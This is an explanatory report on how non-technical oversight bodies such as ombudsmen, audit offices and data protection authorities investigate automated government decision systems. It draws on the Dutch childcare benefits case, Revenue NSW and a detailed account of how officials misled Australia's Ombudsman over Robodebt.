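# How non-technical oversight bodies build the capacity to investigate AI systems

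## The oversight bodies, their powers and the systems they examine

Oversight bodies are public institutions that check whether government, and in some fields business, acts lawfully and treats people properly. They include ombudsmen, inspectors general, data protection authorities, audit offices, courts and public inquiries. Most hired their staff to work with paper files, with lawyers to read statutes, auditors to follow money and caseworkers to settle complaints. They now also have to investigate automated decision-making, the use of software to make, or largely determine, a decision about a person. Public authorities use such software in decisions about benefits, debts, school places and police stops.

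The Dutch National Ombudsman is one such office. It had 170 people for 17 million citizens, according to its annual report to parliament (Nationale ombudsman, 2016). In 2025 it received 23,001 requests, wrote 483 letters and 41 reports, and opened seven new investigations, according to the Ombudsman's *Do what is necessary*. One case in that report concerns a couple who no longer trusted the agency handling their debts. The Ombudsman's staff heard both sides and concluded that the local authority should take the matter up with the agency. Suppose the next complaint comes from a woman who lost her benefit when the municipality stopped it after a scoring model put her near the top of a list of suspected fraudsters. To find out why, the same staff would have to understand a model they could not have built, and they may not know which file holds the answer.

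*Netherlands* (Verboeket and van den Brink, 2026), a survey of Dutch law on automated decisions, cites a 2024 count by the Netherlands Court of Audit in which authorities reported 433 AI systems, 120 of them in use. Most of those 120 do internal work and do not directly affect citizens. The rest include systems that help inspectors decide whom to check.

### What each body does

An ombudsman is an independent official who investigates complaints of unfair or unlawful administration and can usually recommend remedies but not order them. The 2005 English text of Dutch law in Legislationline's *Constitution; National Ombudsman Act; General Administrative Law Act* lets anyone petition the National Ombudsman, who may also start an own-motion investigation, one that needs no complaint. The police can bring in a witness who ignores a summons. After investigating, the Ombudsman determines whether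 the authority acted properly. The Ombudsman cannot investigate general government policy or generally binding regulations. If a program correctly applies a harsh regulation, the Ombudsman therefore cannot investigate the regulation itself, but may still be able to examine how officials used the program and treated the people affected.

Australia's Commonwealth Ombudsman covers most of the federal administration. *Oversight Legislation Amendment (Robodebt Royal Commission Response and Other Measures) Bill 2024*, a briefing by Fellows for members of parliament, describes two ways the office can get information. It can put questions to the head of an agency, who faces no sanction for failing to answer, or it can serve a formal notice, which it is an offence to ignore.

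The Parliament of Australia's *Oversight Legislation Amendment (Robodebt Royal Commission Response and Other Measures) Act 2025* (2025) widened these powers after Robodebt, an unlawful automated scheme for raising welfare debts. The Act took effect on 15 February 2025 and requires officials to use their "best endeavours" to assist the Ombudsman. After giving written notice, investigators may remotely read and copy the electronic records of an agency or its contractors. An agency head or contractor who fails to give reasonable help with this access commits an offence, unless helping would unacceptably risk the security of the records or the system. The remote-access power covers "documents or other records", but the Act does not explicitly mention running an agency's model on test cases.

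After an investigation, the Commonwealth Ombudsman cannot compel an agency to carry out a recommendation, or even to reply to one. Agencies still accept most of them. *Actions Speak*, the office's review of what agencies did with its advice, reports that they accepted 69 of 75 recommendations. That figure excludes investigations of individual complaints, and an agency that accepts a recommendation may not act on it.

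An inspector general audits or investigates one department or one field of government. Australia has separate inspectors general for taxation and for intelligence, two fields that lie largely outside the Commonwealth Ombudsman's remit. The Inspector-General of Taxation examines individual tax decisions and, as Fellows notes, the systems of tax administration. Examining systems suits software well, because one fault in a program can affect thousands of files that each look normal on their own. The 2025 Act gave this inspector general the same remote access to records and placed the same duty to assist on tax officials.

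A data protection authority enforces privacy law against companies and public bodies. In Europe, its powers come from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016). Under Article 58, an authority can demand any information it needs for its tasks, carry out audits, enter premises and gain access to "data processing equipment and means". It can then order changes, ban the processing of data or impose a fine. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2021), which supervises the EU's own institutions, takes up cases after complaints and press reports, on its own initiative, and through a yearly audit plan that ranks targets by risk.

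These powers are strong, but they apply only where a system processes personal data. Dutch legislators have also made a general exception for fully automated decisions that involve no profiling, provided that the authority takes suitable measures to protect people's rights. Verboeket and van den Brink conclude that data protection law puts only limited constraints on government algorithms.

An audit office examines government spending and performance and reports to parliament. (The Netherlands Court of Audit is an audit office, not a court of law.) It chooses its own subjects and does not need a complaint to begin. Australia's Auditor-General can direct a person in writing to provide information, and PASAI, the Pacific association of audit offices, reprints this provision as a model of unrestricted access. Audit staff may also enter premises and copy documents, and the occupier must give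 them "all reasonable facilities", under a clause reproduced in the Parliament of Australia's *Review of the Auditor-General Act 1997*. According to the Victorian Auditor-General's Office's *Access and Disclosure* (2024), every jurisdiction in Australia and New Zealand gives its auditor-general access to documents, systems and people. Any obstacles auditors there have met have traditionally come from officials, without support from the statutes.

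A court decides disputes that others bring to it, and a tribunal does the same for a particular class of disputes, often reviewing government decisions. Their rulings are binding, but they do not start cases themselves and they depend heavily on the evidence the parties put forward. In the Netherlands, a person who contests a single decision goes to the administrative courts, while challenges to the use of an algorithm as such go to the civil courts, as do class actions. In an administrative case, the authority must hand over the documents relating to the case. Verboeket and van den Brink explain that Dutch case law counts relevant electronic data among those documents, and that an authority needs compelling reasons to keep them confidential.

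A public inquiry is a temporary body that a government sets up to examine one matter. In Australia the most powerful kind is the royal commission, which can summon witnesses and require documents under its own statute. It publishes findings and recommendations and then dissolves. The royal commission on Robodebt took just under eleven months.

The table sets the six side by side. Details differ from country to country; the entries follow the Dutch, Australian and EU rules above.

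| Body | How a case starts | What it can compel | Order or recommend | What it produces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ombudsman | Complaint or own-motion investigation | Information, documents and witnesses; in Australia also remote access to records | Recommends | Finding on the conduct of officials, with recommendations |
| Inspector general | Complaint or own initiative | For Australian taxation, much the same as the Ombudsman | Recommends | Report on a department or a field of government |
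| Data protection authority | Complaint, press report, own initiative or audit plan | Any information it needs; access to personal data, premises and equipment | Orders | Binding decision, such as a reprimand, a ban or a fine |
| Audit office | Own choice of subject | Information, documents and entry to premises | Recommends | Audit report to parliament |
| Court or tribunal | Claim or appeal by a party | Documents relating to the case; testimony | Orders | Judgment that binds the parties |
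| Public inquiry | Decision of the government | Witnesses and documents | Recommends | Public report |

### Four kinds of system

Dutch law has no general definition of an automated administrative decision. In the justice ministry's guidelines, "algorithm" covers nearly anything a computer executes to solve a problem or inform a decision, from simple rules to deep learning. Investigators will find it more useful to sort systems by what there is to inspect.

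The simplest systems apply fixed rules written by people, such as a program that calculates a student's grant from age, address and parental income. The Dutch student finance agency and tax office use rule-based systems to issue decisions in bulk without an official's involvement. The evidence is the source code (the program's human-readable instructions) and the law it should carry out. Once a programmer has put the code into plain sentences, a lawyer can compare the two line by line. Because the same input always gives the same result, an investigator can also recalculate a complainant's result by hand from their file.

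A statistical risk model scores cases by how likely they are to be wrong or fraudulent, so that staff check the highest scores. Spotting raised risks was the main use of algorithms that Dutch authorities reported in a 2018 survey, and the tax office's choice of parents to check in the childcare benefits case relied on such a model. The points come from patterns in past cases; no legislator or official wrote them as rules. A scorecard is the table that shows how many points the model gives for each characteristic. Take an invented one for social assistance:

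- missed appointment: 30 points
- change of address in the past year: 20 points
- shared housing: 10 points

Suppose officials visit everyone who scores 50 or more. A claimant who missed an appointment and recently moved scores 50 and gets a visit. Her neighbour, who also moved and shares a flat, scores 30 and does not. Anyone can follow this arithmetic, but it doesn't show whether the scorecard affects some groups more than others. If recent immigrants move house more often than other claimants, they will get the 20 points for a change of address more often, even though the scorecard has no entry for origin. Finding this out takes a bias test, a statistical comparison of how the system treats different groups of people. The investigator needs the scores of many claimants and a way to tell who belongs to which group. The past cases also matter, because a model that learned from skewed checks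 will repeat the skew.

Some risk models change while they are in use. A municipality might retrain its fraud model every month on the results of the latest home visits. By the time someone complains, the model that scored them may have been replaced, and the investigator has to recover that version and the data that went into it. Retraining can also reinforce a model's mistakes. If officials visit only people with high scores, the new data will include little about anyone else, and a group that the model wrongly suspected will keep accounting for most of the fraud they find. In the Netherlands, the Archive Act covers information about government algorithms, so authorities must keep it orderly and accessible. A separate Dutch law on data-sharing partnerships forbids them to use algorithms, particularly self-learning ones, whose results nobody can trace and verify.

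A chatbot that answers residents' questions about building permits may run on a general-purpose AI model, which could also summarise case files or draft letters. An investigator can learn very little from the model's source code, which mostly describes how to multiply and add long lists of numbers. The model's behaviour depends on the numbers themselves, often many billions of them, which the developer sets by training the model. Nobody can yet tell by reading these numbers how the model will answer a given question. Small changes of wording can alter the answer, and the same question can get different answers on different days. Investigators therefore have to study the model's behaviour, using logs of past conversations, the instructions that the municipality gave the chatbot, and the answers to test questions. The model usually belongs to a company, which may replace it with a new version,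 so an investigator may need records that the municipality never had.

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. As models improve, one that counted as frontier AI two years ago may be ordinary now. Many town hall chatbots do not run on frontier models.

### Investigative capacity

Investigative capacity is what a body needs to reach a sound finding about a system, and it has five parts. First, the body needs notice of a problem, from a complainant, a journalist or its own monitoring. Second, it needs legal access, meaning the right to demand records, question people and enter premises. Third, its staff need enough technical understanding to make sense of what they receive. Fourth, they need data, computing power, and either a copy of the system or a way to run cases through it, so that they can check what they receive by testing. Fifth, the body needs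 the power to follow up and find out whether the authority fixed the fault.

An investigator uses both legal access and technical skill, but an office gets them in different ways. A parliament can create a right of access on a fixed date, as Australia's did in February 2025, while skill depends on whom the office can hire, train and keep.

In 2022 and 2023, researchers from the European Union's Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) interviewed 70 people at the data protection authorities of all 27 member states. Most thought the GDPR's requirements and tools were adequate in theory, but several described their authorities as "mostly unprepared" to understand and supervise new technologies such as AI. Some explained that they had to recruit through civil-service competitions, which tend to attract generalists. Some also wanted wider legal powers, including the power to investigate under cover.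 These are the impressions of staff, who have reason to want bigger budgets, and no one tested how well they could examine a system.

Legal powers and technical knowledge are each of limited use without the other. The auditor-general of the Australian Capital Territory can require a person to produce "a stated document", in the words of the statute that PASAI reprints, so someone in the audit office has to know which documents to name. An investigator who has never heard of training data will not ask for it, and the agency can comply fully with the notice without handing it over. A university statistician may know which bias test to run on a municipality's fraud model but have no right to see the model's scores.

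## How a faulty system comes to an oversight body's notice

Oversight bodies learn of faulty systems from complaints, tips, the press and lists they compile themselves. An ombudsman relies mostly on complaints. France's Defender of Rights, the national ombudsman, received nearly 141,000 in 2024. According to the Défenseur des droits (2025), the office has 256 staff, most of them lawyers, and 620 volunteers who receive the public around the country. It handles 80% of complaints by mediation, and three quarters of those mediations end in a settlement. A settlement helps the person who complained, but it can close the file before anyone asks whether software caused the problem.

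### Complaints

Munish Ramlal, the ombudsman for the Amsterdam region, wrote to fellow ombudsmen in February 2026 that people rarely complain about digitalisation as such. In the Ombudsman Metropool Amsterdam's *Letter of Concern* (2026), he gave examples of what they complain about instead: algorithms that check them repeatedly, and wrong chatbot answers that the authority fails to correct.

One fault can reach an ombudsman as several seemingly unrelated complaints. Suppose benefits software treats every wage payment as a month's pay. Some employers pay every four weeks, or thirteen times a year, so the software records double income in one month. One claimant complains that her benefit has stopped. Another has received a demand for repayment, a third has lost a rent discount that depended on the benefit, and a fourth says only that nobody answers the phone. The ombudsman's office files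 these under benefits, debt, housing and service, and gives them to four caseworkers. Each caseworker can use a payslip to resolve the individual complaint. To find the fault, someone would have to compare the four files and notice that all four people are paid every four weeks.

In the Australian state of New South Wales (NSW), people complained to the Ombudsman that the state had taken money from their bank accounts. Some had nothing left, and some had only had welfare payments in the account. The debt collector, Revenue NSW, used software to select people with unpaid fines and sent banks a file of thousands of orders every night. It issued 6,905 orders in 2010–11 and more than 1.6 million in 2018–19. According to the NSW Ombudsman's *Annexure A* (2021), neither the complainants nor the office knew at first that Revenue NSW had automated the process.

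The office therefore first treated the complaints as cases of hardship. Revenue NSW responded by protecting a minimum balance from August 2016, and two years later it added a machine-learning model meant to spare vulnerable people. The Ombudsman was satisfied with these steps but still doubted that the process was legal. Under the Fines Act, an authorised official must be satisfied that enforcement is allowed before making an order. Barristers hired by the Ombudsman concluded that the process was unlawful between early 2016 and March 2019 because no official had considered this question. People who had just found their accounts empty were unlikely to raise this legal problem in their complaints. The Ombudsman later formally found that the process had been unlawful, and the NSW Government announced that Revenue NSW would carry out all his recommendations.

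In NSW, a rising number of complaints about one agency alerted the office. The Dutch National Ombudsman began with much less evidence in February 2016, when a lawyer complained that the tax office was late in answering seven objections from three of her clients. The tax office had stopped their childcare benefit, and she added that it had done the same to every family using one childminding agency. The Ombudsman widened the inquiry to all 232 families. Van den Berg, Alhadjri and Mulder (2017), in *Geen powerplay maar fair play* ("fair play, not power play"), found that the tax office had decided to end the payments before asking the parents for any evidence. It missed the legal deadline for 160 of the families' 390 objections (41%), by eighteen months on average. By November 2016 it had upheld just over half of the objections it had decided.

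The tax office told the investigators that it had taken some time to realise that so many clients of one agency were objecting. It had all the objections on file and was still slow to notice the pattern, so an ombudsman who sees only a handful is even less likely to notice it.

The investigators came across a software problem. Parents could not claim again from 1 September 2014 because the system already held that date as the end of their old claim. The tax office said it would have accepted a start date of 2 September or later, but it had deliberately not told the parents this. The lawyer disputed that later dates worked. The Ombudsman did not settle the point because most parents had probably applied from 1 September. The Ombudsman found that the tax office had obstructed the parents.

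Van den Berg and colleagues never mention a risk model, although the tax office used one to choose which parents to check. The lawyer's complaint didn't point to it either. The tax office had come to suspect this agency after reports of possible abuse, followed by unannounced visits to twenty childminders. The Ombudsman could therefore reach a sound finding on how the tax office had treated these families without learning about the model. He recommended apologies and compensation. During the 2018–2019 parliamentary session, a member of the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of the Dutch parliament, said it had taken five years, six sets of parliamentary questions and reports by two ombudsmen to get an apology from the tax office.

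Complaints are a particularly poor way of detecting bias. If a model selects a woman for a fraud check, she sees her own letter but cannot see that her neighbours got none. The NSW Ombudsman, Paul Miller, suggested in the foreword to his office's *The new machinery of government* (2021) that complaints and court review may be too slow or too individual to deal with algorithmic bias. Rules on access also keep some people from complaining. For example, the Ombudsman Association's *Call for evidence* (2026) points out that anyone in the UK with a complaint about a benefit paid by central government needs a member of parliament to pass it to the ombudsman.

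### Tips from affected businesses and insiders

The director of the Dutch childminding agency saw the pattern long before the Ombudsman did. He started sending emails and complaints in October 2014, sixteen months before the lawyer's complaint, and got no satisfactory answer. He put the number of families who had lost their benefit at 232, which the tax office could neither confirm nor deny even in 2017. About half of the parents had left his agency by November 2014.

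A business like the director's can see what has happened to all its customers and when it began, but it knows little about anyone else's customers and has its own money at stake. The director was also under suspicion, which gave officials a reason to discount what he told them. An investigator could have checked his count against the tax office's payment records without trusting him. The lawyer was in a similar position. She represented about 45 of the parents and noticed that officials sometimes decided identical cases differently.

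Insiders may know that a model exists and what its files are called, which outsiders can rarely find out. A tip about childcare benefits reached the Dutch data protection authority in April 2017, four months before the Ombudsman published his report. But most insiders know only their own part of the work. One clerk at a tax office counter noted that a couple had brought what looked like the right papers. According to a lawyer, many of her clients left the counter with confirmation that their papers were complete, and the tax office later refused them for lack of proof. The clerk could have described the couple's visit but may not have known why another department refused their claim.

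### Journalism

A journalist can collect documents and accounts from many people without waiting for any of them to complain. Press reports can prompt a body such as the EDPS to open a case. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on harm involving AI, lists 2024 coverage by *Wired* and Amnesty International of the algorithm used by France's social security system. Such coverage may come late. According to the *Wired* headline, algorithms had been policing welfare systems for years.

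Newsrooms also choose stories that will interest readers, so a scandal over welfare fraud is more likely to get coverage than a small error in a licence fee. They also cannot compel an authority to hand over its records. The *AI Algorithmic Risks Report Netherlands Summer 2024* lists the media, audit offices and ombudsmen among those who oversee AI in local government, and describes all of them as short of capacity and expertise.

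### Inventories

After the Revenue NSW case, the NSW Ombudsman did not know how many other agencies used similar software, so it commissioned university researchers to find out and published the results in *A map of automated decision-making in the NSW Public Sector* (2024). The Netherlands Court of Audit (2024) asked 70 central government organisations for a list of their AI systems and interviewed 11 of them in depth. The Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), which oversees freedom of information at the federal level, used a cheaper method. For its report *Automated decision making and public reporting under the Freedom of Information Act* (January 2026), staff searched the websites of 23 agencies that had legal authority to automate decisions.

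| | NSW Ombudsman | Netherlands Court of Audit | OAIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| How it gathered information | Voluntary survey, then letters to all state departments | Lists requested from 70 organisations, 11 interviews | Search of 23 agency websites and outside sources |
| What it looked for | Automated decision-making, including support for human decisions and systems planned within three years | AI systems in use, on trial or ended | Public disclosure of automated decision-making |
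| What it found | 275 systems: 198 state, 77 local | 433 systems, including 120 in use and 167 experimental | 4 agencies disclosed use, 2 more probably used it, 17 unclear |

The NSW researchers first recorded 213 systems. To meet university ethics rules, the Ombudsman put no pressure on anyone to answer the survey, and several major departments didn't answer it. Once the researchers had finished, the Ombudsman sent each department the list of its systems, announced that it would publish the full list, and asked what was missing. Every department replied, including those that had ignored the survey. The Ombudsman did not send a similar letter to local councils, and only 35 of the 128 had answered the survey. Departments and councils differ in other ways, but the departments' replies suggest that an ombudsman can get more answers by writing to departments, without using any legal powers.

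The office could not check whether the answers were accurate or complete. Few departments had a single unit that knew about all their systems. Some officials assumed that a system did not count if a person took part in the decision. A few thought that even publishing a system's name might create a security risk. Some admitted informally that they feared unwanted scrutiny, which gave agencies with doubtful systems a reason to leave them out of their answers.

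The Netherlands Court of Audit concluded that Dutch organisations had a similar incentive to play down risk, because EU law will place extra conditions on high-risk systems. The organisations classified most of their systems as "minimal risk". They had not weighed the risks against the benefits for more than half of their systems, and they did not know whether 35% of the systems in use performed as expected. The government had set up a public register of algorithms after the childcare benefits scandal (Dutch News, *Government use of AI unregulated and open to risk*, 2024), but only 5% of the 433 systems appeared in it. An ombudsman who consulted the register about a complaint would usually have found nothing on the system involved.

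The OAIC wanted to know what an ordinary person could find out with a few simple searches, so its staff did not ask the agencies whether they automated decisions. Of the 23 agencies, nine mentioned automation without confirming that they used it, and ten did not mention it. One regulator said on its website that it did not use AI in decisions without human oversight, but the OAIC's staff found in the explanatory notes to a legal instrument that the regulator calculated fees automatically. For most of the agencies, the OAIC could not establish whether there was any system to investigate, because an agency with legal authority to automate a decision may not have done so.

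None of the three inventories tested whether the systems worked properly or lawfully. Such a list would have included the Revenue NSW software, but a reader would have needed the bank customers' complaints to see why it mattered. In the NSW map, fewer than half of the systems reported to the researchers had any legal input at the design stage, which gave the Ombudsman one warning sign to pursue.

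### Searching for faults or waiting for complaints

Ombudsmen disagree about how much time to spend looking for faults that nobody has reported. The Ethics and Integrity Commission's *Ombudsman Review* is examining this question in the UK, where the ombudsmen for Wales and Northern Ireland can open investigations on their own initiative. In an update on 2 November 2026, the commission wrote that this power had clearly helped uncover the mistreatment of people who could not easily complain. It also warned against diverting ombudsmen's resources from individual cases, whose number is rising partly because of AI. It plans to publish its final report in February 2027.

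The strongest evidence for investigating without waiting for complaints comes from Wales. The ombudsman there had never received a complaint about homelessness, but an own-initiative investigation found systemic maladministration. The Ombudsman Association, which represents complaint-handling bodies in the UK and Ireland, says this shows that the people worst affected may not know their rights or may be unable to use them. Software that wrongly turns homeless people away could go unreported for the same reasons. The association opposes letting ministers choose what to investigate, because an ombudsman investigates the government and a minister might order an inquiry to embarrass a predecessor.

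The Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between customers and financial firms, argues in *Our response to the Ethics and Integrity Commission Ombudsman Review* (2026) that firms and their regulators are usually best placed to spot a systemic problem early. A complaint reaches the ombudsman only after the firm has had a chance to resolve it, and a large number of similar complaints can overwhelm the complaints system. The service therefore prefers to share what it learns with the financial regulator, which can set rules or arrange compensation for everyone affected.

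This argument is weaker for government software. The Dutch tax office did not recognise a wave of objections from one agency's clients, and few NSW departments had an overview of their own systems. An ombudsman cannot count on an authority for early warning of a problem the authority cannot see. But an ombudsman with the power to start an investigation still needs to know where to look. The Dutch National Ombudsman already had that power in 2017, but his investigators began with a lawyer's complaint and never reached the risk model.

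An office also has to choose carefully what to investigate. At its 2025 rate of seven new investigations a year, the Dutch National Ombudsman would need about seventeen years to examine all 120 AI systems in use in central government, even if it investigated nothing else.

Complaints could help with that choice if people knew which software had affected them. The NSW Ombudsman wants agencies to state, when they explain a decision, whether and how much they used automation, what information the system processed, how it works, and its date and version. Caseworkers could then record the system and version with each complaint. In the invented wage example, the complaints about the stopped benefit and the repayment demand would carry the same program name, even though two caseworkers had the files.

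## Obtaining documents and checking what officials say: the Ombudsman and Robodebt

From November 2016 to March 2017, Australia's Commonwealth Ombudsman received 331 complaints about debts raised under the Robodebt scheme, according to an official answer to the Parliament of Australia. The office could demand documents and had lawyers who could interpret welfare law. By 10 March 2017, its staff had concluded in a draft that the law did not authorise the way the scheme calculated debts. A month later, the acting Ombudsman, Richard Glenn, published his report without that conclusion, and the scheme continued until late 2019.

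The investigators had to deal with two departments. Human Services ran Centrelink, the benefits agency, and operated the scheme. Social Services was responsible for welfare policy and had its own lawyers.

### Income averaging

People on benefits reported their earnings to Centrelink every fortnight, because the Social Security Act sets most payments fortnight by fortnight. Employers reported earnings to the tax office for a whole year or a whole period of employment. Robodebt compared the two and, if they differed, asked the person to explain the difference online. If the person did not reply, or accepted the employer's figure, the system divided that figure evenly over the fortnights it covered, a method called income averaging.

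Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights and then loses her job. She spends the next 13 fortnights on benefit and truthfully reports that she earned nothing. Her employer reports A$26,000 for the year. Averaging spreads this over 26 fortnights and assigns A$1,000 to each, so she seems to have hidden A$13,000 while on benefit. Under an invented rule that cuts the benefit by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight, Centrelink would conclude it had overpaid her A$450 a fortnight, or A$5,850 in all. It could then add a 10% penalty, even though she owes nothing.

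An investigator can find the fault with her payslips and a calculator. To see that it is also a legal fault, the investigator has to read the Act, which bases her entitlement on what she earned in each fortnight. Checking the source code line by line would not have helped much, because the program did what its designers wanted and correctly divided 26,000 by 26.

Officials defended averaging as an old practice. *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, Self Employed Australia's selection from the 2023 report, compares the old practice with the new. Compliance officers used to examine the file and could require information from the employer. They averaged only in limited circumstances, often after the person had agreed that the result matched their real income. Robodebt averaged automatically, and people had to disprove the result with records up to five years old. The first round covered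 866,857 possible overpayments. The Royal Commission calculated from pilot results that 60% of the planned reviews would probably produce inaccurate debts, because those debts would be based on averaging.

### What the investigators asked for and what they received

The emails and notes in the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) show the Ombudsman's investigation day by day. On 22 December 2016 an investigator asked Human Services for its briefings to the minister and any documents on how the system might affect the accuracy of debts. On 6 January officials demonstrated the system and told the Ombudsman's staff that the method of calculating debts had not changed, and that Centrelink had always averaged income when it could not get fortnightly figures. Louise Macleod, an acting senior assistant ombudsman, wrote in her notes that Human Services was to send the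 section of the Act that allowed averaging, and that her colleague was to ask the office's own counsel how to interpret it. The investigators were therefore asking the right legal question four days before the own-motion investigation opened on 10 January.

Social Services had asked its lawyers the same question two years earlier. In December 2014 they advised that the legislation did not support using averaged annual income to work out fortnightly entitlements. An official emailed this advice to senior colleagues on Sunday 15 January 2017, the day before they met the Ombudsman's staff. Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary, led for Social Services at the meeting. The Royal Commission later found that she had failed to tell the investigators about the advice.

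On the day of the meeting, a policy official phoned a departmental lawyer to ask about averaging as a "last resort". The lawyer later said she vaguely remembered talk of needing to find a legal basis for it. On 24 January she advised that it was lawful, but warned that she was answering "on a general basis", without details of the information used. Social Services now had old legal advice against averaging and new advice in favour, which it had sought after the investigation began.

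On 19 February Macleod asked the department for any legal advice it had received on averaging income, whether in the past or for the current system. The lawyer who had written the 2017 advice pointed out that the request also covered the earlier advice. A policy official disagreed, arguing that the Ombudsman wanted only advice on using averaging as a last resort. The lawyer's manager sided with her, and on 22 February the policy staff agreed to send both. But the reply that reached Wilson the next afternoon contained only the 2017 advice. She answered "fine to go", and the department sent it eleven minutes later. The National Anti-Corruption Commission inferred that Wilson had played a part in removing the earlier advice.

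Macleod asked Social Services again the following day. Human Services had given her office a 2015 briefing for ministers, in which officials wrote that Social Services considered a change in the law necessary. Macleod quoted the passage and asked for the advice behind it, along with any related notes, documents or emails.

On 1 March Social Services sent the 2014 advice with an explanation of why it no longer mattered. In the first draft, an official had written that it was "unclear" whether the department had misunderstood the plan in 2014 or Human Services had later changed it. An executive who had not worked on the plan at the time suggested that Human Services had adjusted it to meet the department's concerns. The next draft stated this as fact. Wilson asked for one change, "apportioning" instead of "smoothing", and approved the text.

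The explanation was false on the key point, because the plan the lawyers had considered in 2014 and the scheme that followed both gave people a chance to respond and averaged the income of those who did not. The department also left out its instructions to the lawyers for the 2014 advice, which would have shown how similar the plan and the scheme were.

Human Services was selective too. A task list from a meeting on 3 February included legal advice that "the department thinks would be useful" to the Ombudsman, which let the department decide what was useful. Its lawyers sent advice on the online process, but none on averaging. The Ombudsman's staff noticed another gap in the advice, which assumed that a person would make each decision. At the Royal Commission in 2023, counsel showed Macleod several documents she had never seen, including emails warning that the scheme might be illegal. "It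 annoys the hell out of me," she said (The New Daily, *Department withheld robodebt advice*, 2023).

### Officials' influence on the draft

On 30 January the Ombudsman's office sent Human Services an outline of its report and invited comments. That afternoon an official told colleagues that they had "a great opportunity to effectively co-write the report". He said the investigators were short of time and could copy and paste the department's wording into their text. Another senior official wanted to "take out problem areas", particularly the sections on accuracy and fairness. He also objected to the words "improve" and "clarify", because they suggested that something was wrong with the system. Jason McNamara, a former senior official, admitted to the Royal Commission that he had tried to influence the Ombudsman, according to InDaily's *Robodebt officials ‘co-wrote’ Ombudsman’s report* (2022).

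An ombudsman has good reason to show an agency a draft, since investigators make mistakes and officials know their own systems. But investigators also need to check the wording officials send back against evidence that the agency did not choose. Officials used the phrase "last resort" to suggest that averaging was rare, and the obvious check was to ask how many debts were based on it. The pilot results would have given an early indication. Failing that, the investigators could have drawn a hundred recent debts at random and counted those not supported by payslips or employer's figures. A caseworker can do this without training in statistics.

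The claim that the method had not changed needed a similar check. In his report, Glenn accepted that the data matching itself was unchanged. Three months later, in the conference paper *Lessons learnt about digital transformation and public administration* (2017), the Commonwealth Ombudsman's office made the distinction that the officials had blurred. The calculation was the same, but the information that went into it was different. Compliance officers used to enter earnings they had checked, whereas the system could now enter a yearly total divided by the number of fortnights.

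### The missing legal analysis

In Appendix A of the draft report, dated 10 March 2017, Macleod and her legal team described how the system averaged income and identified what was wrong with it. They concluded that no statute authorised the averaging and rejected Human Services' argument that an official guide to social security law did. A tribunal member had reached much the same view two days earlier in a single case.

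Somebody removed the appendix before publication. The National Anti-Corruption Commission describes the removal as unexplained, so it is uncertain whether the lobbying by Human Services played any part. Glenn told the Royal Commission that he had still had doubts about the department's legal advice and should have referred the matter to a tribunal, according to InDaily's *Dept kept documents about robodebt legality from Ombudsman inquiry* (2023). The Ombudsman Act allowed him to make that referral.

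The published report, Glenn (2017), in *Centrelink’s automated debt raising and recovery system*, appeared on 10 April. Glenn criticised the letters to the public, the website and the planning of the project, and made eight recommendations. But he also wrote that his office had examined the system's business rules and was "satisfied the debts raised by the OCI are accurate", given the information available to the department at the time. (OCI stood for Online Compliance Intervention, the scheme's official name.)

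The qualification makes the sentence almost meaningless. If the department knows only that the woman in the example earned A$26,000 in a year, then A$5,850 is the "accurate" debt on the information available. The investigators had confirmed that the system followed its own rules. Their answer on whether those rules were lawful was in the appendix that Glenn did not publish.

### How the report protected the scheme

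On the day of publication Alan Tudge, the minister responsible for Human Services, tweeted that the report "shows system calculates debt accurately", without repeating the qualification. The tweet is reproduced in Junkee's *An Independent Report Has Slammed Centrelink's "Deficient" Robo-Debt System* (2017), whose title shows that the report could also be read as damning. Both sides could quote Glenn's report, but the minister could use the favourable finding to keep the scheme going.

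The Royal Commission judged that the investigation "did more harm than good", according to The Canberra Times' *Doubts over robodebt lawfulness should have been obvious*. In its view, Glenn's silence and lack of clarity had given the scheme a "veneer of legitimacy" and helped its defenders deflect criticism. Even in 2026, the National Anti-Corruption Commission summarised the 2017 report as finding that the system complied with legislation, although the same publication described the draft appendix that concluded the opposite.

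The Ombudsman's office raised the legality of averaging again in 2018. Officials replied that they were using the best available evidence, and that they used averaging only when people had not provided their own. The Royal Commission said that officials had "fobbed off" the Ombudsman with this reply.

In a second investigation, Glenn's successor, Michael Manthorpe, checked whether the departments had carried out the eight recommendations and whether this had worked. The Commonwealth Ombudsman (2019) announced in April that he was pleased to find "significant progress". His submission to parliament five months later, *Inquiry into Centrelink's compliance program* (Manthorpe, 2019), described the recommendations as concerning fairness, transparency and usability, and listed four more. The departments could carry out all twelve, sending clearer letters and giving people a phone number to call,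 and still raise unlawful debts.

The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019. By then, its Solicitor-General had advised that parts of the method were unlawful, and a Federal Court case was ending. The government repaid A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off A$1.751 billion in debts.

### What two later inquiries could prove

The Royal Commission had far greater means than the Ombudsman. It issued 200 notices for information and 180 for documents, and the Commonwealth handed over more than 958,000 documents. It heard 115 witnesses over 303 hours, according to Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). The commission cost A$33.6 million and could require witnesses to answer even if their answers incriminated them, according to IPAA Queensland's *Unpacking the Robodebt Royal Commission* (2023). Glenn's office had three months and was also handling its other complaints.

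With those means, the Royal Commission established who had known what. The Senate Legal and Constitutional Affairs Legislation Committee's *Introduction and key issues* reprints the Commission's finding that both departments had acted "to deceive the Ombudsman's office" and had thwarted one of the best chances to end the scheme. The Commission also blamed weaknesses in the Ombudsman's processes. The office had relied on informal requests and never issued a formal notice, because it assumed public servants would follow their code of conduct.

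The Royal Commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC), which questioned more than 40 witnesses and published its findings in March 2026. The NACC found that Wilson had engaged in serious corrupt conduct by intentionally misleading the Ombudsman. It made a similar finding against Mark Withnell of Human Services, who had misled Social Services officials in 2015 while they were preparing the plan for Cabinet. It cleared the other four of corrupt conduct, including a Social Services executive who, according to the Royal Commission, had also knowingly misled the Ombudsman.

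The National Anti-Corruption Commission was also less critical of Wilson than the Royal Commission had been. The Royal Commission believed she had deliberately withheld the instructions for the 2014 advice. The National Anti-Corruption Commission thought she had probably never considered whether they were relevant. It also doubted that a non-lawyer would necessarily have understood Macleod's first request as covering the 2014 advice, since two policy officials had independently read it more narrowly.

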